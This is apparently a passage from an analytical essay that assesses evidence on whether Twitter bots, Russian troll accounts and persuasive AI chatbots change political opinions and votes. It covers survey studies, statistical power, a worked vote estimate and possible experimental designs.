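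The step from bots to people's tweets has a different problem because it relies on which tweets came first, as the Granger test in the Adelaide study does. Gorodnichenko and colleagues assume that people can respond to bots within ten minutes but that bots don't respond to people that fast. Their data contain exceptions. For every ten popular tweets by people about Brexit, bots produced about two retweets in the first ten minutes, and other people produced 40. Two is few in total but many for such a small group of accounts, and most of the example bots in the paper's appendix retweet politicians, campaigners and newspapers. If Nigel Farage said something striking, his supporters and the bots that retweeted him could all react within minutes, and the method would treat the bots' reactions as a cause of his supporters' reactions.

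To check whether bots and people were just reacting to the same events, the economists controlled for the number of news stories in each interval, and the results hardly changed. This makes it less likely that both were following newspaper headlines. The control accounts less well for shared reactions to a popular tweet or a remark in a televised debate, which may not produce a news story right away.

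They also looked for people who changed sides. Among accounts with at least 20 original tweets, about 10 per cent in Britain and 6 per cent in the United States tweeted for one side, retweeted a bot from the other, and then tweeted for that other side. It is impossible to tell whether the bots contributed to these switches without knowing how many people made the same switch after retweeting a person. Some of the switches may also be sarcasm or quotation, because the researchers used keywords to decide which side a tweet supported.

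### Indirect routes

Bots could influence politics without persuading the people who read their posts, most plausibly by getting topics onto trending lists. Puyosa found that in Ecuador it took only about 100 users to get one attack on a candidate onto the list. The retweet measurements described above don't cover this route. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think*, González-Bailón said further studies would have to test whether bots had more impact by hijacking hashtags or gaming the ranking of content.

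Bots could also influence opinion through journalists. A reporter who mistakes a trending hashtag for public opinion can spread it to people who have never used Twitter. Targeting well-connected users with bots presumably serves a similar purpose on Twitter itself.

Harassment works differently, because its purpose is to stop people from talking. The bots that flooded Russian activists' hashtags in 2011 didn't need to convince the activists of anything. If abuse drives a candidate or a campaigner off the site, the posts that person would have written never reach other users or appear in a collection of tweets. To measure this effect, researchers would need to follow targeted people over time and compare the change in how much they post after an attack with the change among similar people who weren't attacked.

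These routes are all possible, and some are well documented as tactics, but their effects on opinion are mostly unmeasured. Those effects are hard to detect by the usual method of comparing people who saw the posts with people who didn't. If bots push a slogan onto a list the whole country sees, both groups have been exposed to it, and the comparison will show no difference even if the slogan changed minds in both.

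### Surveys of people exposed to Russian trolls

Two research teams have linked what people encountered on Twitter to their survey answers. Both studied the Internet Research Agency, whose accounts were largely run by paid writers posing as Americans, so the results are evidence about trolls and apply to bots only by analogy. Trolls are probably more persuasive than bots, since a person can invent a character and answer questions, while most bots in the studies above mainly retweeted.

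Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. The polling firm YouGov interviewed them in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter gave the researchers the IDs of 4,256 Internet Research Agency accounts, so they could see which respondents had liked, retweeted or followed one, or had a friend who mentioned one.

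About 19 per cent had interacted with the trolls at some time. To measure an effect, though, the researchers needed people whose first contact fell between the two interviews, and there were only 44 of them. They compared these with 1,106 people who had had no contact, on six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100
- whether they would mind working with its members or having one marry into the family
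- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their opinions on ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

Contact with the trolls had no significant effect on any of the six. It made up, on average, only 0.1 per cent of these people's likes, mentions and retweets on Twitter. The best predictor of contact was whether someone already followed mostly politicians and commentators from their own party. Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls may have failed to polarise Americans because they mostly reached people who were already polarised.

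With 44 people in one group, the study could easily have missed an effect. A simple comparison of groups of 44 and 1,106 has the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.43 standard deviations. If people's answers on the 0-to-100 scale typically shifted by 20 points between interviews, that would be about 9 points, a very large effect for a few tweets to have. The paper's statistical adjustments would make somewhat smaller differences detectable. A second analysis used one question about ideology that YouGov had asked between February 2016 and April 2018. This raised the number of people who had contact with trolls to 213 and lowered the detectable effect to about 0.2 standard deviations. The second analysis also found no significant effect, even for people who had interacted with trolls three times or more.

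The main analysis also came a year after the election and after Twitter had suspended many of the trolls, which cut the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. It did not measure voting, and it left out people who supported neither party.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 election itself in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. YouGov interviewed 1,496 Twitter users in April 2016 and again in late October, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers listed every account each person followed and retrieved the 1.2 billion posts those accounts had made over eight months. They then searched these for tweets from accounts Twitter had identified as part of foreign campaigns.

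Eady and colleagues estimate from these data that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one tweet from the Russian accounts. Just 1 per cent of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of about four Russian tweets a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as over the whole period, those 15 people averaged nearly 280 Russian tweets a day, while the least exposed 90 per cent averaged one every 11 days.

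The tweets also went mainly to people who were already inclined to vote for Trump. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Most people saw the tweets without following the trolls who wrote them. By election day, retweets by ordinary accounts made up between 75 and 80 per cent of the exposure.

The researchers compared each person's answers in April with their later answers to see whether people with more exposure had changed more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, or in how far apart people thought the candidates were. For votes, they used a model to predict the changes under respondents' actual exposure and under no exposure, and compared the two. The difference was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump,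 with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 towards him.

Eady and colleagues also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 opinion outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but political advertising usually has smaller effects than that. They cite a large field experiment in which issue advertisements moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations, and research in which campaign videos and Facebook advertisements changed votes by about 0.7 points. The study would therefore have missed a Russian campaign that was as effective as ordinary American political advertising.

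Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the influence of anything stable, such as party or education, but not of things that changed during the campaign. Someone who was warming to Trump over the summer might have started following his supporters, who retweeted the trolls. The change of mind would then have caused the exposure. This bias would make the trolls look more effective than they were, so it can't easily explain why the study found no effect, though other biases might. The study also measures what was in people's feeds, but not which tweets they read, and it doesn't cover other platforms or Russia's hacking of emails.

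Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. People who believe that foreign accounts chose their president have less reason to trust the next election. Exaggerated bot counts could also weaken trust in elections and lead people to dismiss real opponents as bots.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

Neither of those studies involved accounts that posted text written by modern language models, and experiments in 2026 show that such models can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion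 Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

A chatbot in an experiment is better placed to persuade people than a bot posting in a feed. Participants have agreed to take part, and they read the chatbot's messages because they have to answer them. The chatbot can also find out what they think and reply to their objections. A bot's post competes with everything else in the feed, and most people scroll past it in a second or two. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure".

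How closely people read a message may matter more than whether they can discuss it. Argyle (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI, some of which tailored the message to the person or discussed it with them. All four changed attitudes, but tailoring and discussion had little more effect than a single generic message. A bot's post could therefore work as well as a conversation if people read it as carefully as participants in an experiment do, but it is doubtful that they do.

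Unlike a single chatbot, a network of bots can make an opinion look popular. Bots that use language models can also start conversations in the replies to people's posts. If many people answered them, the experiments with chatbots would become more relevant. To estimate the bots' effect, researchers would then need to know how many people answer and how long they keep replying.

### From posts to votes

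Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two things that have to happen before a message changes a vote: the voter has to receive it, and then has to accept it. The same division gives a rough estimate of what bots could do in an election. All the percentages in this example are assumptions:

| Step | Assumption | People |
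|---|---|---|
| Voters | | 1,000,000 |
| Use the platform | 20% | 200,000 |
| See bot posts | 30% of users | 60,000 |
| Change their vote because of them | 1% of those who see them | 600 |

In one line, 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 600 votes, or 0.06 per cent of the total.

The calculation does not include the bot share. Whether bots were 5 per cent or 50 per cent of the accounts in the discussion, the answer would be the same as long as 60,000 people saw their posts and 1 per cent of those people changed their vote. A higher bot share might go with a larger audience, but it doesn't have to. Ten thousand bots that follow only one another add nothing to the 30 per cent, and a single bot could add a great deal if a celebrity retweeted it.

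The effect of the 600 votes on the result depends on their direction. If all 600 people switch from candidate A to candidate B, A loses 600 votes and B gains 600, so the gap changes by 1,200 votes, or 0.12 percentage points. If they stay at home instead, the gap changes by 600 votes. If bots work for both sides, as they did in Ecuador in 2017, 360 people might switch to B and 240 to A, which changes the gap by 240 votes.

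The first two percentages can in principle be measured. Surveys show how many voters use a platform, and the platform has records of which posts it displayed to whom. The third is mostly guesswork, and the number of votes changed is proportional to it. With 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, bots change 60 votes, and with 5 per cent they change 3,000. Anyone who claims that online manipulation decided an election, as GISWatch did for Quito's mayoral race, should give readers at least a defensible range for each of these numbers.

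Eady and colleagues' results provide one such range for the Russian trolls. They put Twitter's users at 21 per cent of American adults, or 210,000 per million. Their interval for votes covers the average effect across all Twitter users in the study, exposed or not, so it replaces the last two steps. At its upper end, a net 0.78 per cent of users switched from Clinton to Trump, or about 1,600 per million adults. At its lower end, about 2,400 switched the other way, and the central estimate is about 400 towards Clinton. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, 1,600 switches would change the gap between the candidates by about 0.33 percentage points. Trump's margin in Wisconsin was 0.77 points, so the trolls would have needed more than twice the largest pro-Trump effect in the interval to decide the state, unless their audience there was unusually large or easy to persuade.

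### Designs that could measure an effect

The most direct way to learn whether bots change opinions is to randomly assign who sees their posts. The people who see the posts and those who don't would then be alike in everything else, including party and interest in politics, so any later difference between the groups must come from the posts or from chance. Bail and colleagues say the most valid design would be to send troll-style messages on a real platform, but that doing so would be highly unethical.

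In an earlier experiment, researchers offered some of their survey respondents, chosen at random, money to follow a bot they had built, which showed messages from leading figures in the opposing party. According to the title of the resulting article, exposure to opposing views can *increase* polarisation. A bot can therefore move opinion in the opposite direction to its messages, which is another reason not to infer influence from what bots say. However, the researchers paid people to follow this bot, and political bots normally have to find an audience without paying it.

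A platform could avoid the ethical problem by removing posts instead of adding them. It would hide posts by suspected bots from a random half of its users throughout a campaign and survey both halves before and after. Detection errors would matter less than they do in estimates of the share of bots, because the experiment would measure the effect of the accounts it hid, whether or not they were bots. The experiment would miss effects that spread from one half to the other, for instance if users who still saw bots' posts repeated their arguments to friends who didn't.

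Such an experiment would need a very large sample. In the example above, 30 per cent of users see bot posts and 1 per cent of those change their vote, which is 0.3 per cent of all users. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points in a candidate's support, a survey needs about 436,000 people in each group, more than twice as many as use the platform in the example. Asking the same people before and after reduces the number needed, because most of them don't change their minds. If 5 per cent switch sides during a campaign for other reasons, about 87,000 people in each group are enough, but that is still nearly 60 times as many as Eady and colleagues had in their whole study. Researchers with smaller samples can look for changes in opinions or knowledge, which may be larger than changes in votes.

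Researchers can link surveys to people's feeds without a campaign's cooperation and without manipulating anyone. Eady and colleagues' design could be improved in several ways. With records of which posts the platform displayed, researchers would not have to assume that people see what the accounts they follow post. The EU's procedure for vetted researchers might provide such records. Frequent short interviews would make it easier to tell whether opinions changed before or after the exposure. Exposure is so concentrated that a random sample will contain few heavily exposed people, so researchers should deliberately recruit more of them. Even with these changes, exposure would not be random, and people who follow different accounts would still differ in ways that no questionnaire covers.

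Takedowns are closer to an experiment. When a platform suddenly removes a network of accounts, people who had been receiving its posts no longer get them, while everyone else's feed stays the same. Suppose researchers were already interviewing both groups beforehand. After the takedown, support for the network's candidate falls from 52 to 49 per cent among people who used to get its posts, and from 47 to 46 per cent among the others. Support fell by 3 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, so losing the posts reduced support by an estimated 2 points. This assumes that support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which researchers can partly check by seeing whether it moved in parallel in the months before.

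The timing of the takedown has to be known exactly and be unrelated to other political news. In its 2019 announcement about Ecuador, Twitter said only that it had removed the accounts "earlier in the summer", which is too vague. Interviews also have to be under way before the takedown, and outsiders rarely know that one is coming. Even a perfect study of this kind measures only what happens when the posts stop. Someone already convinced by a year of posts may stay convinced, in which case researchers will find no effect.

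Operators' days off can serve the same purpose. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* compares US presidential candidates' betting odds on Russian public holidays, when the trolls posted less, with the odds on other days. The holiday dates are known years in advance and American voters are mostly unaware of them, so the drop in trolling should be unrelated to other campaign events. The trolls' choice of audience, which complicates the surveys, is not a problem here. But a campaign includes only a few such holidays, so major American news on any of them could distort the result. Betting odds also reflect what gamblers expect, which may change even if no voters change sides.
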